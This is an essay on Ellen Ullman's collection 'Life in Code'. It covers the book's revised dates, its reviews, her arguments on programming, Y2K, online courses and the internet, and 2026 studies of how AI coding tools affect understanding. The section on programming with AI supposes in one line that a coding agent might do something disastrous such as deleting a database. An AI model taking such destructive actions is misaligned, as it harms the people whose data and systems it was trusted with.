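# Ellen Ullman's essay collection "Life in Code" (2017)

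## The book, its revised essays and its reviews

*Life in Code: A Personal History of Technology* is a collection of 17 essays about programming, the internet and artificial intelligence. Its author, Ellen Ullman, is an American writer who worked for about twenty years as a software engineer. MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published the book on 8 August 2017. The essays date from 1994 to 2017. Some record what Ullman thought at the time, but she reworked others long after the year printed at the head of the chapter. The year given for one essay, about a cat, cannot be right.

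Ullman was born in Queens, New York, in 1949 and took an English degree at Cornell University. In 1971 she helped to run the Ithaca Video Project, which bought a Sony Portapak, an early portable video recorder, with a state arts grant. She moved to San Francisco soon afterwards. In *Life in Code*, Ullman (2017) dates her first computer program to 1978. She taught herself to program and took only one course in it. In 1981 she got a job on the mainframe of a department-store chain without knowing COBOL, the business programming language it ran on. Later she was the first engineer at a software startup, where she spent two years building a library of interface code. When she left, she sold back most of her stock, as her contract required. Five years later the company went public, and the engineers who had stayed became very rich. By the 1990s she was working as a consultant.

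Ullman's first book, *Close to the Machine* (1997), is a memoir of her life as a programmer. The title is her phrase for work on code that only machines or other programmers use, which carries the most prestige among engineers. Morgan Meis, introducing a 2017 interview with her (Meis, *Ellen Ullman: We Have to Demystify Code*), says people often call the memoir a "cult classic". Two novels followed: *The Bug* (2003), about a software fault that nobody can find, and *By Blood* (2012), which has nothing to do with computers.

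### Contents and first printings

The five parts of *Life in Code* cover, in order, the work of programming, the first internet boom and its collapse, robots and artificial intelligence, the past (in three pieces), and the startups and online courses of the 2010s. The essays are arranged by subject, so they are not always in chronological order.

| Essay | Date | Earlier printing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside of Time | 1994 | *Resisting the Virtual Life*, 1995 |
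| Come in, CQ | 1996 | *Wired Women*, 1996 |
| The Dumbing Down of Programming | 1998 | *Salon*, 12–13 May 1998 |
| What We Were Afraid of As We Feared Y2K | 1999–2000 | Portions in *Wired*, 1 April 1999 |
| The Museum of Me | 1998 | *Harper's*, May 2000 |
| Fiber Optic Nights | Early 1999 | None credited |
| Off the High | 2000 | *Salon*, 13 April 2000 |
| To Catch a Falling Knife | 2002 | None credited |
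| Programming the Post-Human | 2002 | *Harper's*, October 2002 |
| Is Sadie the Cat a Trick? | 2003 | None credited |
| Memory and Megabytes | 2003 | *The American Scholar*, autumn 2003 |
| Dining with Robots | 2004 | *The American Scholar*, autumn 2004 |
| While I Was Away | 2012 | None credited |
| Close to the Mainframe | 2014 | A small part in *Wired*, 16 April 2013 |
| The Party Line | 2015 | None credited |
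| Programming for the Millions | 2015 or later, by its endnote | None credited |
| Closing essay, on startups and the 2016 election | Early 2017, by its events | None credited |

Most of the right-hand column comes from the book's acknowledgments, where Ullman credits nine earlier printings. The count of nine magazine pieces and eight new ones in Shelf Awareness' *Life in Code* review (2017) probably comes from there too. That count is slightly off, because "Outside of Time" and "Come in, CQ" first appeared in book anthologies, and the acknowledgments omit "The Museum of Me", which *Harper's* printed in May 2000. The magazine's web page for Ullman's *The O.S. in twilight* (1997) lists "The Museum of Me" among her other pieces. So at least ten of the 17 essays had appeared before in some form, though "Close to the Mainframe" overlaps only slightly with its earlier version.

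In the credits on the book's last pages, Ullman indicates how much the older essays have changed. She lists five simply as having "first appeared" elsewhere. "Off the High" appeared "in somewhat different form", and "Come in, CQ" in "very different form". Only "some portions" of the essay on Y2K (the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000) had appeared before.

The front of the book has only a one-sentence note that the year on each chapter "reflect[s] the time it was written". The essays on programming, the first boom and artificial intelligence have no introductions or postscripts, and nothing distinguishes old sentences from new ones. Ullman is more exact in an endnote to "Programming for the Millions", where she explains that she describes an online course as she watched it in 2013, and that the 2015 version looked different.

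### Signs of later revision

"The Museum of Me", dated 1998 in its chapter heading, attacks the idea that each person should get a private version of the world online. Ullman lists far-fetched beliefs that the web keeps alive, including that Saddam Hussein's weapons "still lie beneath the sands of Iraq". That example makes sense only after the invasion of March 2003 and a search that had found nothing. Jihad Watch, the site she gives for it, also started in 2003. She therefore wrote the passage at least five years after the date in the heading and at least three years after *Harper's* printed the essay.

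"Fiber Optic Nights" describes bars and building sites in SOMA, the San Francisco district South of Market where Ullman lived, over three months in early 1999. On its first page she is squeezed in behind "the blogger Wonkette", Ana Marie Cox, though Wonkette began in 2004. This label alone is weak evidence that the essay was written later, since Ullman may have added it to old notes to help readers place Cox. But she credits no earlier printing, and the heading, "Three Months in Early 1999", reads more like the date of the events than of the writing.

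The cat essay is a clearer case. Its chapter heading gives the date as 2003, but Ullman's cat Sadie died in 2004 at the earliest. Sadie was nineteen when Ullman came home from interviewing the roboticist Rodney Brooks in Boston, which Ullman places in March 2001, and twenty-two in her final year. Ullman also describes a shrine to Sadie that she kept up for a long time and eventually took down. She looks back on the death throughout the essay, so a stray detail added later cannot explain the discrepancy.

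The verb tenses in "Come in, CQ", an essay about an email romance with a colleague, show its layers of revision. One passage is in the present tense of the mid-1990s ("This craze for the internet"). A few pages earlier, Ullman recalls in the past tense how few people were online, and calls the engineers' habits "the programming life that awaited us all". Near the end she comes across "an old article" about the Coast Guard's last Morse transmissions, on 31 March 1995, though in an essay of 1996 that article would have been about a year old.

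Even an essay whose credit doesn't mention changes may have been lightly revised. In "The Dumbing Down of Programming", Ullman replaces Windows with Linux, an operating system whose source code (the program text that people write and read) is open to everyone. She calls its creator, Linus Torvalds, "Finnish-American". He had lived in California since 1997, so she could have used the phrase in 1998, but it fits better after 2010, when he became an American citizen.

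Some changes plainly serve the collection as a whole. "Dining with Robots" brings back the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's example of a chair with the word "again", and refers to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the man who called people "meat machines". Both appear in "Programming the Post-Human", three chapters earlier. "To Catch a Falling Knife" has a passing joke about faucets that makes sense only to someone who has read "The Museum of Me".

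One impossible date is most likely a slip of memory rather than a sign of revision. Ullman remembers two boys playing Sonic the Hedgehog around Christmas 1990, but the game came out in 1991. She qualifies the memory with "I think".

She also kept passages that a writer polishing her record would have removed. The 1998 essay still describes the national air-traffic control system as "soon-to-fail", although it got through the date change. "Programming the Post-Human" still refers to a book from 2000 as the linguist George Lakoff's "most recent book". The revisions look piecemeal, more like fixes to what bothered her on rereading than an attempt to seem wise.

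### New examples and new arguments

The Iraq line is a new example of a general point, that people can now abandon the common stock of facts without leaving home. The point doesn't depend on the example, but the addition makes the age of the surrounding passage uncertain. The essay was already titled "The Museum of Me" when it appeared in *Harper's* in 2000, so its central image, a culture in which everyone visits a private museum and has nothing to tell anyone else, was in print by then.

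The Y2K essay changed more deeply. *Wired* ran its version as "The Myth of Order" in an issue dated 1 April 1999, before the outcome was known. According to the subheading, the real lesson of Y2K was that software, like any natural system, runs "out of control". The version in the book includes an economist's forecast from October 1999 and a New Year's Eve party at which the lights stay on. It now ends with Ullman's gratitude to the programmers and testers, whom everyone had blamed in advance. She credits them with keeping the systems running and insists that the danger was real.

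The chronology of the book's version is also doubtful. Ullman writes it as a diary that begins on 12 February 1999, with a visit to a brokerage firm in early March and a long call with a Federal Reserve programmer two weeks later. Magazines finalize their pages weeks before the cover date. If either interview was in the portions *Wired* printed, Ullman must have moved it to a later date for the book.

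"Off the High" is harder to judge. It reports on an April 2000 privacy conference at which several well-known technologists lost faith in encryption as a sufficient defence. *Salon* published it as "Twilight of the Crypto-Geeks" four days after the conference closed, so Ullman recorded that loss of faith at the time. In the book, the essay ends with small investors rushing back into the stock market to buy technology shares, and the new title also points to the market. That ending gets its force from the crash that followed. Ullman may have sensed the crash coming, as some people did that month, but I would not credit the essay with a forecast on this evidence.

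### The reviews and the question of foresight

Reviewers liked the book. J. D. Biersdorfer, who had praised the "cool, efficient voice" of *Close to the Machine* in *The New York Times* in 1997, reviewed *Life in Code* for the paper's Book Review twenty years later. In an extract on City Lights' page for the book, Biersdorfer writes that it feels like "both a prequel and a sequel" to the earlier memoir, and that its questions about robotics and artificial intelligence resonate. In a longer extract on Book Marks, Biersdorfer reassures "non-nerds" that Ullman can turn her technical adventures into stories for them.

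Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review, calling it "sharply written" and "politically charged". It also called the book a memoir, which describes some chapters better than others. Publishers Weekly judged the collection as eloquent as *Close to the Machine* and did not rate the new essays above or below the old ones. The *San Francisco Chronicle* included it in its list of the best books of 2017. In *00111010 00101001*, Moher (2020) ranked Ullman among the sharpest writers on technology, culture and feminism, having never heard of her before receiving the book as a Christmas present.

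These reviews contain few complaints. Publishers Weekly mentions "frustrated rants" and "philosophical meanderings", but in a sentence of praise. Another reviewer, excerpted by Book Marks, calls the cats, dairy farmers and Julia Child "ancillary tales", and counts them among the ways Ullman reaches the universal through the specific. Booksellers and review aggregators choose flattering extracts, so the praise probably looks a little more unanimous here than it was in the full reviews.

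The dates matter most when people praise the book as prophetic. The publisher's page, FSG Originals' *Life in Code*, recommends it as a guide to the last twenty years "and the next twenty". Meis describes it as a chronicle running from 1994 to the present. Bookforum's *The present as seen through the eyes of a Silicon Valley pioneer* opens with a long retelling of "Come in, CQ", the essay Ullman says she changed most. Ullman also relies on the dates in the closing essay, where she traces Donald Trump's use of Twitter back to what she saw happening in 1998.

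Ullman still deserves much of the credit for foresight, despite the revisions to her essays. "Outside of Time" was published in 1995, and her acknowledgment does not indicate that she rewrote it. The essay ends with the warning that everyone may soon live as programmers do, alone and out of step with other people's time. "The Museum of Me" already had its central image in 2000, and "Programming the Post-Human" argued against bodiless intelligence in 2002.

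Other passages deserve less credit as predictions. In "Fiber Optic Nights", Ullman watches workmen lay cable outside her building and sees a threat to the hopes of 1999 in AT&T, "soon to possess and control the bits". In "While I Was Away", dated 2012, she describes learning in 2006 that AT&T had been giving Americans' phone records to the National Security Agency, which reminded her of the cable. The printed version of the cable scene contains a name from 2004, and there is no earlier printing to check it against. Ullman may well have had the suspicion in 1999, but the scene is better evidence of how she later remembered the boom than of what she predicted during it.

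Macmillan's page for a later edition repeats the 2017 description and adds some praise, but does not mention a new preface, an afterword or corrected dates.

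## Programming, forgotten knowledge and who gets to write code

The opening essay, "Outside of Time" (1994), moves from how programmers work to how everyone else may soon live. Ullman describes programming as translating the untidy things people know about, say, an invoice into exact instructions. Programmers have to keep many details in mind, and every interruption makes them forget a few, which causes a bug. They therefore prefer email to phone calls. Ullman once had to design a graphical interface with a man who could not do it by talking, so the team designed it entirely by email. People who work like this fall out of sync with everyone around them.

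Programmers also rank one another by how far their work is from ordinary users. Engineers call code close to the machine "low", and writing it brings more money, more respect and more freedom to be odd. Ullman's office mate Frank had drifted from low-level code to a query tool for ordinary users. He resented the work, did it poorly and ended up in sales support. He earned more there, but his old colleagues spoke of him as if he had died. Ullman finds the same ranking on a tour of conferences, where she sees many women among the trainers and technical writers, a few among the graphics programmers and hardly any among the chip designers.

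An interface designer has to think of the user as a fool. A system that never crashes must survive anything a user might do, so its designer spends months imagining stupid actions and blocking them. Ullman gives the example of a Mac backup program that finds a defective disk and offers only an "OK" button. In 1994 companies were promising films, tickets and hotel bookings on demand through such interfaces. Ullman expected the code to carry the engineers' assumptions to users, above all that a person would rather deal with a machine, alone and at any hour, than with somebody else.

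Ullman's most disturbing example of engineers' thinking is a conversation in a software company's cafeteria. A project team calculates how many years it would take to eliminate a recessive genetic disease carried on the X chromosome. The engineers treat the number of years as the only thing to minimize. Rewards for carriers who don't have children reduce it, fines reduce it further, and so do prison and forced sterilization. Then someone proposes killing every carrier, which would take one generation, and the others are delighted. When Ullman points out that the Nazis did that, one engineer replies that his wife would say something like that, and that Ullman is clearly "not a real techie".

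In his review for the journal *Technoculture*, Michael Salvo (2018), who teaches professional writing at Purdue University, quotes most of this scene and writes that it would be funny if such men had less cultural power. He may read a little too much into the scene, which shows how a few engineers talked over lunch. Ullman does not connect the talk to any product. The "OK" button is her one example of contempt that reached a user's screen, and it is much milder. Even mild contempt would be enough for her prediction to hold, though, because tools made by people who work alone at odd hours will probably suit that way of living.

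"Come in, CQ" (1996) shows this happening to Ullman herself. She and an engineer called Karl email each other for months, mostly at night. The mail program has a blinking cursor where she can type "r" for "reply", and she immediately answers messages she had meant to keep and think about. When they finally have dinner, they talk in turns, as if still sending messages. On the project's mailing list, their colleagues attack one another's work without mercy. One project leader tells her, "We try to encourage arrogance." Most of the women engineers she knows avoid these arguments by walking down the hall to talk to someone in person.

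### Code that nobody understands

In "The Dumbing Down of Programming" (1998), Ullman writes that programmers were now being treated with the same contempt as users. Microsoft's programming tools came with "wizards", dialogue boxes that generate code after a few clicks. One built the skeleton of an application, with windows, menus, printing and search, in six clicks and three minutes. The programmer then filled in the gaps marked "TODO". An advertisement for another toolkit listed the internet protocols it handled and promised, "You really don't need to understand any of them". The White Review's *Women and Technology*, a joint review of *Life in Code* and Claire Evans's history *Broad Band*, says the essay criticises the "fiction" that everything can and should be easy.

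Ullman grants that hiding some complexity is useful and unavoidable, since nobody can know every part of a modern system, but she worries about what happens when something breaks. She recalls one project on which programmers trained on Windows quickly produced thousands of lines of code and then could not debug them. Colleagues trained on UNIX, an older system, read slowly through the code and fixed it. This is a single anecdote, and Ullman may favor the UNIX programmers because she trained on UNIX herself.

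Ullman also describes how knowledge of a program is lost when it stays in use after the people who wrote it have gone. Each new programmer adds a little understanding to the code and leaves, until nobody knows the whole problem, or which solutions the first team rejected and why. A company can still run such a program but can no longer rethink it. In Ullman's example, IBM told the Federal Aviation Administration in 1998 that nobody was left who understood the inner workings of the air-traffic control computer. She calls programming "a collective exercise in incremental forgetting". Salvo connects the phrase with Ullman's digging through her own old machines, but in the essay it refers to the whole profession.

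"Close to the Mainframe" (2014) is a small counterexample. At the department-store chain where Ullman worked in 1981, a weekly report had shown a column of zeros for ten years, and six programmers had failed to find out why. She had the code printed on paper and read it like a book, marking her place with pencils. After some weeks she saw that the program calculated the right figure under one name and then saved a different figure, whose name had an underscore where the other had a hyphen. A predecessor had set that second figure to zero during some abandoned debugging. Nobody at the company understood the program, but a patient reader could still recover what it did. (The calculation as Ullman prints it has a fault of its own. It divides this week's sales by last week's, so a 2 percent rise would come out as 1.02.)

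### Y2K as a test

The year-2000 problem raised the same question for the whole industry. Ullman insists that the two-digit year was not a bug, because a bug makes a program do something its author did not intend, and programmers had left out the "19" on purpose. Storage was scarce, working memory was scarcer, and every program until then had run in a year that began with "19". By the time memory was cheap, companies had built newer programs around the old ones. At a brokerage firm she visited, the web software depended, several layers down, on a late-1960s mainframe with programs that "nobody thinks about". Rewriting them had always seemed less urgent than giving brokers and customers something new.

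Ullman prints a few lines of COBOL to show the danger. The program compares a new year with the current year. If the new year is less than or equal to the current one, it treats the date as an error and calls a routine that ends the program. At the turn of the century, the new year is 00 and the current year is 99, so the program stops.

Ullman overstates the problem when she suggests that such code would go on failing forever. The comparison fails only when the two years fall on opposite sides of the rollover. A year later, the program would compare 01 with 00 and work correctly. This also explains a trick that Ullman enjoyed but did not quite understand. Two railroad employees told her that their company had set its network's clocks back to 1972, a year with the same weekdays as 2000. That postponed the rollover by 28 years.

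In New Orleans, the oil company Texaco let Ullman watch a device fail. The device, a metal box about the size of a paperback, measured the flow through a pipeline and stamped each reading with the date and time. Fred Cook, who had helped write its code, set the clock to ten seconds before midnight on 31 December 1999. The date rolled over to "01/01/:0".

The colon probably has a simple cause. In the standard table of character codes, the colon comes directly after the 9. A program that adds one to 99 gets 100, which is ten tens and no units. If it looks up the tens digit by counting ten places on from 0 in the table, it lands on the colon. After a second test the device showed "01/01/:1" and the central computer gave the year as 101, which fits a system that counts years from 1900. (Ullman prints the starting date of the second test as 1 January 2000, but the result makes sense only if it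 was 31 December.)

The box kept running, unlike the COBOL program, but the central computer rejected its data as "not current". Texaco collected about thirty thousand data points from its equipment and could not bill its customers without them. If it lost contact with its field devices for more than four hours, the law required it to shut down its wells.

Y2K mostly contradicted Ullman's claim that nobody can rethink old code. The Texaco engineers told her they had written most of their code themselves. A programmer at the Federal Reserve, whom she calls Jim Fuller, was repairing programs he had probably written decades earlier. Where the source code was missing, his team turned the machine's zeros and ones back into a form people could read, and worked on that. The process was slow, but it worked "if you're careful enough". Companies could recover the knowledge as long as they paid for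 the work and the original programmers were still around to ask.

Fuller had a different gap in his knowledge. He had been a programmer for thirty years, but he needed a magazine-style disaster story to learn everything the Federal Reserve did. He and Texaco's project manager each trusted their own systems and feared everyone else's. Organizations would not tell one another how their repairs were going, partly because they feared lawsuits. Much of the dread in the essay comes from this secrecy, which reading more code would not have fixed.

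At a conference in San Francisco, the economist Edward Yardeni blamed the Y2K problem on programmers who had worked for decades without "adult supervision", and the audience applauded. Ullman was too angry to speak. In her essay she answers that managers, corporate officers and venture capitalists, not programmers, decide which systems a company replaces and where its money goes, so Yardeni should have blamed them. She adds that people discover what they want next only by using what they have. The designers of the IBM PC, for example, assumed a single user who would never run more than one program at a time.

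Her answer is convincing about the failure to replace old systems, but it seems to conflict with "Outside of Time", where the engineers' assumptions shape everyone's life. Both can be true if executives decide what gets built and engineers decide how it affects the people who use it.

### Who gets into the room

In "Programming for the Millions" (2016), Ullman urges outsiders to enter programming and share engineers' power, so her argument depends on engineers having some. Algorithms, the exact steps that programs carry out, now affect trade, credit and social life, yet hardly anyone they affect knows what a program is. She wants the public to learn enough to see that people write programs, that the writers' biases get in, and that people can change the programs. Most learners need never program for a living, but some will get hooked, as she did, and she imagines them in design meetings.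 One asks why a delivery app serves only "select ZIP codes". Another tells the data scientists that their records describe the past, and that people who did badly then appear in the records only as bad risks, if at all.

Ullman thinks public schools should teach programming but sees little prospect of it, so she signed up for three free courses on Coursera. She already knew some Python, the language of the first course, and enrolled to see how beginners would fare. Salvo mistakenly writes that she was there to learn to code. Four men from Rice University taught the course. They opened with a game of rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and made it the first required project. An optional exercise printed a line from a Monty Python film, and the final project was a game about shooting asteroids. The instructors did not explain the jokes, though the class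 had tens of thousands of students around the world. Ullman thinks the question for any newcomer is "Do you feel invited in?", and she suspects that a laid-off fifty-year-old or a student abroad would answer no.

Ullman also gives the course credit. The lead instructor, Joe Warren, encouraged struggling students, and he deliberately misspelled a word so that students marking one another's work would not punish typos. When a man wrote on the forums that he was failing and would quit, strangers encouraged him and described their own troubles with the course. A friend suggested that the jokes were useful because they warn off people who won't fit in. Ullman was furious, but she concedes that it helps newcomers to know what to expect.

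Tim Roughgarden's Stanford course on algorithms was harder to enter. It taught students to ask how a procedure's running time grows with its input, since an application that suits five thousand users may be useless to five million. The analysis leaves out the particular machine, the network and the deadline. Ullman, who had dealt with all three for twenty years, loved it. But Roughgarden told the online students that he expected "honestly, nothing" of them, and that the automatic grading could not really test deep understanding. He called the grader primitive in 2012, and it was still in use in 2015. In a recording of the same course on campus, he mentioned a million-dollar mathematics prize and told the Stanford students, "For most of you, that would be nothing." He may have been joking. Ullman compares the two uses of "nothing" to show how far apart the audiences were.

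When Ullman asked on the course forum whether anyone was thinking about how people use these algorithms, she got two replies. One was "Uhm", and the other was that the subject was not appropriate. This was in 2013, when the news was full of Edward Snowden's documents on government surveillance.

Ullman had the highest hopes for the third course, Charles Severance's "Programming for Everybody" at the University of Michigan. Before it began, she watched a recorded question session in which Severance quizzed a colleague, Colleen van Lent, on the slang names of menu icons and warned her that she could lose her credibility with her class. Ullman calls this prejudice. The exchange is unpleasant to read, but she condemns Severance on the evidence of one video. She also learned from the video that the course had become a series of four leading towards professional programming. Students would take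 them at their own pace, without forums or teaching assistants. She doubts that beginners will find the encouragement to keep going alone, though she does not describe taking the classes and allows that they may be good.

Salvo, a teacher, took the criticism of the Python course personally. Salvo had filled lessons with Monty Python and Douglas Adams to seem approachable, and now admits to having built "the very barriers I wanted to push aside". The White Review's critic focuses more on working conditions, arguing that nobody can share the care of a child where leaving at five counts as half a day and offices double as playrooms. The critic also faults Sheryl Sandberg's *Lean In* for telling women to fight for a seat at the table without trying to change the culture. Some of Ullman's advice is open to the same complaint, such as her suggestion that newcomers pause Severance's video and stick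 out their tongues at it. Her larger hope, though, is that so many newcomers will arrive that the culture has to change.

Ullman herself had not always wanted to return to programming. In "While I Was Away" (2012), she remembers sometimes standing by wistfully, no longer part of it, as crowds of young men came to Apple's developer conference near her home.

### Programming with AI

People who have never learned to program can now get working code by describing what they want. At the leading AI laboratories, AI writes most of the code. Ullman wanted outsiders to get into programming, and many now can, but they do it with a far more powerful version of the software wizards she warned about in 1998. Several experiments from 2026 bear on how much these programmers understand.

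In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without advance warning, asked the participants to find them.

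| Program | Planted errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, so in this experiment it saved far more time than it added later. The bigger drop came with unfamiliar code, which fits Ullman's point about programmers who inherit other people's work better than her complaint about wizards. But each program was a single short routine, and participants searched it in the same session, when they could still remember much of what they had written. Ullman was writing about large systems that people return to after years.

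The gap was wider when the AI wrote the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students either a coding agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Those with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to extend the game with only the limited chatbot, the agent users lost most of their lead, and they did worse than the other group after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

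The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, including those about which elements their code contained and what a given piece of it was for. They did not do worse on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. That result is less favourable to Ullman, because those questions seem closest to what she means by rethinking a program.

In two other experiments, people who used AI learned or remembered less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises a trial in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn a task with or without AI. Those who used AI saved no significant time and scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48% of the students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those who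 had worked without it.

Ullman's warning about wizards therefore has some support, at least over an hour or two, but nobody in these experiments came back to the code years later. The models Oertel and Balepur used were also much weaker than the best of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model could widen the gap or narrow it.

Ullman also assumed that when code breaks, a person has to fix it. An AI model can now often do that, and six of Oertel's participants already used one to explain code to them. Balepur and colleagues argue that programmers still need to understand their code so that they can work when the AI is unavailable and stop an agent from doing something disastrous, such as deleting a database.

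## The internet, private choice and two San Francisco booms

In "The Museum of Me", Ullman moves from programmers who can work without understanding their tools to shoppers and readers who can get what they want without other people. She calls this disintermediation, the removal of go-betweens such as agents, shopkeepers, editors and curators. The *Harper's* text of the essay, which she later revised, came from a keynote address she gave at the University of Vermont in October 1999.

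The essay opens with a conversation in 1995 between two women at a client's office. They had just spent nearly an hour on the web for the first time, and could not work out whether one of them had clicked on a picture of the library or of City Hall. Ullman thought this harmless until the autumn of 1998, when a company that made equipment for chip factories told passers-by, on a billboard near her home, that the world now really did revolve around them. Ullman writes that all advertisers flatter the customer, but that the computer industry was building a market in which each customer really would shop alone.

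To get people to use that market, companies had to persuade them that brokers and shop assistants were incompetent or crooked, and that self-service was a kind of freedom. Ullman suspects that the companies mainly wanted to save money. The very rich would still have people to serve them, while everyone else would get web pages. She also doubts that self-service on the web is freedom, because a website can change overnight and make an expert a beginner again, whereas the owner of a desktop program can master it and refuse the next version.

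Ullman's comic example is a leaking faucet. In the past she would have taken it to a plumbing supplier, looked at six or eight replacements and installed one the same day. Instead she searched the web for weeks, looked at hundreds of faucets, perhaps thousands, and still did not have one. A salesperson would have told her that only eight or ten good ones in her price range would fit.

She then makes the same argument about beliefs. Before the web, people often had to move to a compound or a series of safe houses to sustain far-fetched ideas, and the discomfort held back cults and extreme parties. Now anyone can live in a "private thought bubble" at home. Ullman's concern in both cases is that people have lost the help of others in choosing, whether they see too many options, as she did with faucets, or too few, as the believer does with opinions.

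Ullman describes democracy as a way of settling differences among people who cannot avoid one another. If everyone can have exactly what they want, they have no reason to compromise. Culture suffers in the same way. David Ross, who ran the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, said in a talk that people no longer needed his building or his taste, because a questioner named Bill could create "the museum of Bill" online. Ullman imagines Bill with his Dutch masters, Mary with her video art and Helene with her French tapestries. Each of them can report only that they visited a private museum and liked it.

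I find this the weakest step. Bill could tell Mary about the Dutch masters because she has not seen them. And shared experience did not give much of a conversation to the two boys in the essay's first example, who had just played the same video game on the same television and still could not agree whether it had stairs or ladders.

Ullman is more convincing when she asks who gets to stay at home. A television commercial of the time, with the line "Wouldn't you rather be at home?", showed a ruined city and then a pretty house with a computer in it. Only some kinds of workers could stay at home, while others had to make, pack and deliver goods to them.

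### Evidence on echo chambers

Researchers have for years tested something close to Ullman's claim about belief, usually under the name "echo chamber" (people hearing mostly from those who agree with them) or "filter bubble" (software narrowing what people see). Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues concluded in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022) that echo chambers were much less common than people assume, and they found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis.

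Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, reviewed 129 studies to find out why scholars still disagree about echo chambers. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Some use social network data on who follows or reposts whom, and these often find echo chambers because people tend to link to others like themselves. Others look at what people read and watch across all their media, often through surveys, and tend not to find them, since someone whose online contacts all agree may still watch the evening news.

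The second kind of study is a better test of Ullman's essay, since she worries about people who lose touch with any shared facts. It is evidence against her account as a description of most people, but weaker evidence against her point about extremists, because a few hundred believers on a website would barely show up in a survey. However, she also asks how a whole society can reach agreement, and a few hundred believers are not enough to show that it can't.

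She also assumed that people would build their bubbles themselves. On today's platforms, software does much of the selecting. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used the site more and moved towards conservative opinions. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. That could explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which turned the algorithm off, found no political effects. According to Nature Asia, X's algorithm also showed users more posts from activists and demoted traditional news outlets.

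Ullman was right that journalists would lose their place between readers and the news. But X's algorithm now does some of an editor's work, so the site's users see a selection curated by someone else. In shopping, too, a few very large companies now stand between buyers and sellers. "Disintermediation" is a good description of what happened to the old go-betweens, but it obscures the fact that new ones have replaced them.

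An automated intermediary may even give readers more in common. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues report an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in autumn 2024. Everyone searched the same archive, but some readers also got an AI-written answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual results. Those readers took in 69% more information on the newspaper's most widely read topics, and their reading also covered more topics.

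Most of that gain comes from counting an AI answer as read once it appears on the screen. If only opened articles count, 35.1% of readers with AI answers saw anything on the widely read topics, compared with 36.9% of readers without them. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of searching a single newspaper, whose editors had already chosen what to cover. Their experiment did not include people who never visit a newspaper's site, the ones Ullman feared for.

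### Losing faith in code

"Off the High" (2000) is about people who had hoped that software could protect them without an intermediary. At the Computers, Freedom, and Privacy Conference in Toronto, one camp wanted privacy laws and the other trusted encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. John Gilmore, a cofounder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted to guarantee privacy "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". The argument had been roughly even in earlier years, but in Toronto Ullman watched four celebrated figures move towards the side that wanted laws.

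The novelist Neal Stephenson, a hero to programmers, said that "social structures" protect people better than cryptography does. He compared relying on encryption to having a fence with a single tall picket, and singled out PGP, the most widely used program for encrypting email. Its creator, Phil Zimmermann, was in the audience. After a silence, he said he had never meant PGP "to be the defense of the lone libertarian".

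Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, accepted an award by videotape. He worried that large retailers were taking over the web, and said that libertarians were used to fighting governments, "not corporations". He began a sentence about regulation but did not finish it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. Diffie liked that it "didn't require trusting anyone else", but now he told the dinner guests that it turned out you did have to trust other people. Personal computers had freed workers from the central mainframe, but the web was moving software back onto machines that someone else controlled. He foresaw employers inspecting people who worked at home, and he called on knowledge workers to organize and bargain together.

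Diffie's argument shows that encryption can keep an eavesdropper out of a message but cannot protect an employee from the company that owns the computer. He is also the only one of the four who clearly changed his mind. Zimmermann spoke only one sentence, under pressure. Berners-Lee was talking about commerce, and he had never relied on code alone, since years before he had founded a consortium to agree on standards for the web.

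Ullman returns to the conference in her closing essay, where she writes that the fears of 2000 have come true. She mistakenly says that Zimmermann ran Lavabit, a secure email service that closed in 2013 when the government demanded information about its users. Lavabit belonged to Ladar Levison. Zimmermann's company, Silent Circle, closed its own email service the day after Lavabit shut down, before receiving any such demand.

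### The first boom

Ullman noticed that no venture capitalists had come to Toronto. In "Fiber Optic Nights", her partly revised account of early 1999, she meets the people they were funding. Startups were moving into SOMA, which still had a lithographer, a marble-fronted union hall and a sweatshop where Chinese women did piecework. She counted construction cranes from her window as a rough measure of whether the boom had gone too far. A homeless man who had done yoga under the bridge approach every night disappeared when crews lit the street to lay cable.

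At a party given by the startup eGroups in an old industrial building, the programmers' folding tables stood end to end with no partitions, which made Ullman think of a sweatshop. The founder's brother was Larry Page, who had started Google with Sergey Brin the year before. Page asked what she was working on, and she said she was fooling around with symmetrical multiprocessing, in which several processors share one memory and divide the work. He immediately asked if she wanted a job.

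She told him she was tired of programming, but she admits to the reader that she felt like a fraud because she had taught herself and lacked the mathematics. She had also been glad to leave the culture of very young men around her. She therefore criticizes the boom as someone who had friends in it, enjoyed the parties and could perhaps have become rich.

"To Catch a Falling Knife" (2002) opens with Ullman wanting to get rich too. In January 2000 she saw vans from the online grocer Webvan all over SOMA and decided to buy its shares, which had halved in three months. Her friend and financial adviser, Clara Basile, asked whether she knew the profit margin on groceries, which was 3 or 4 percent. Webvan was bankrupt by 2001.

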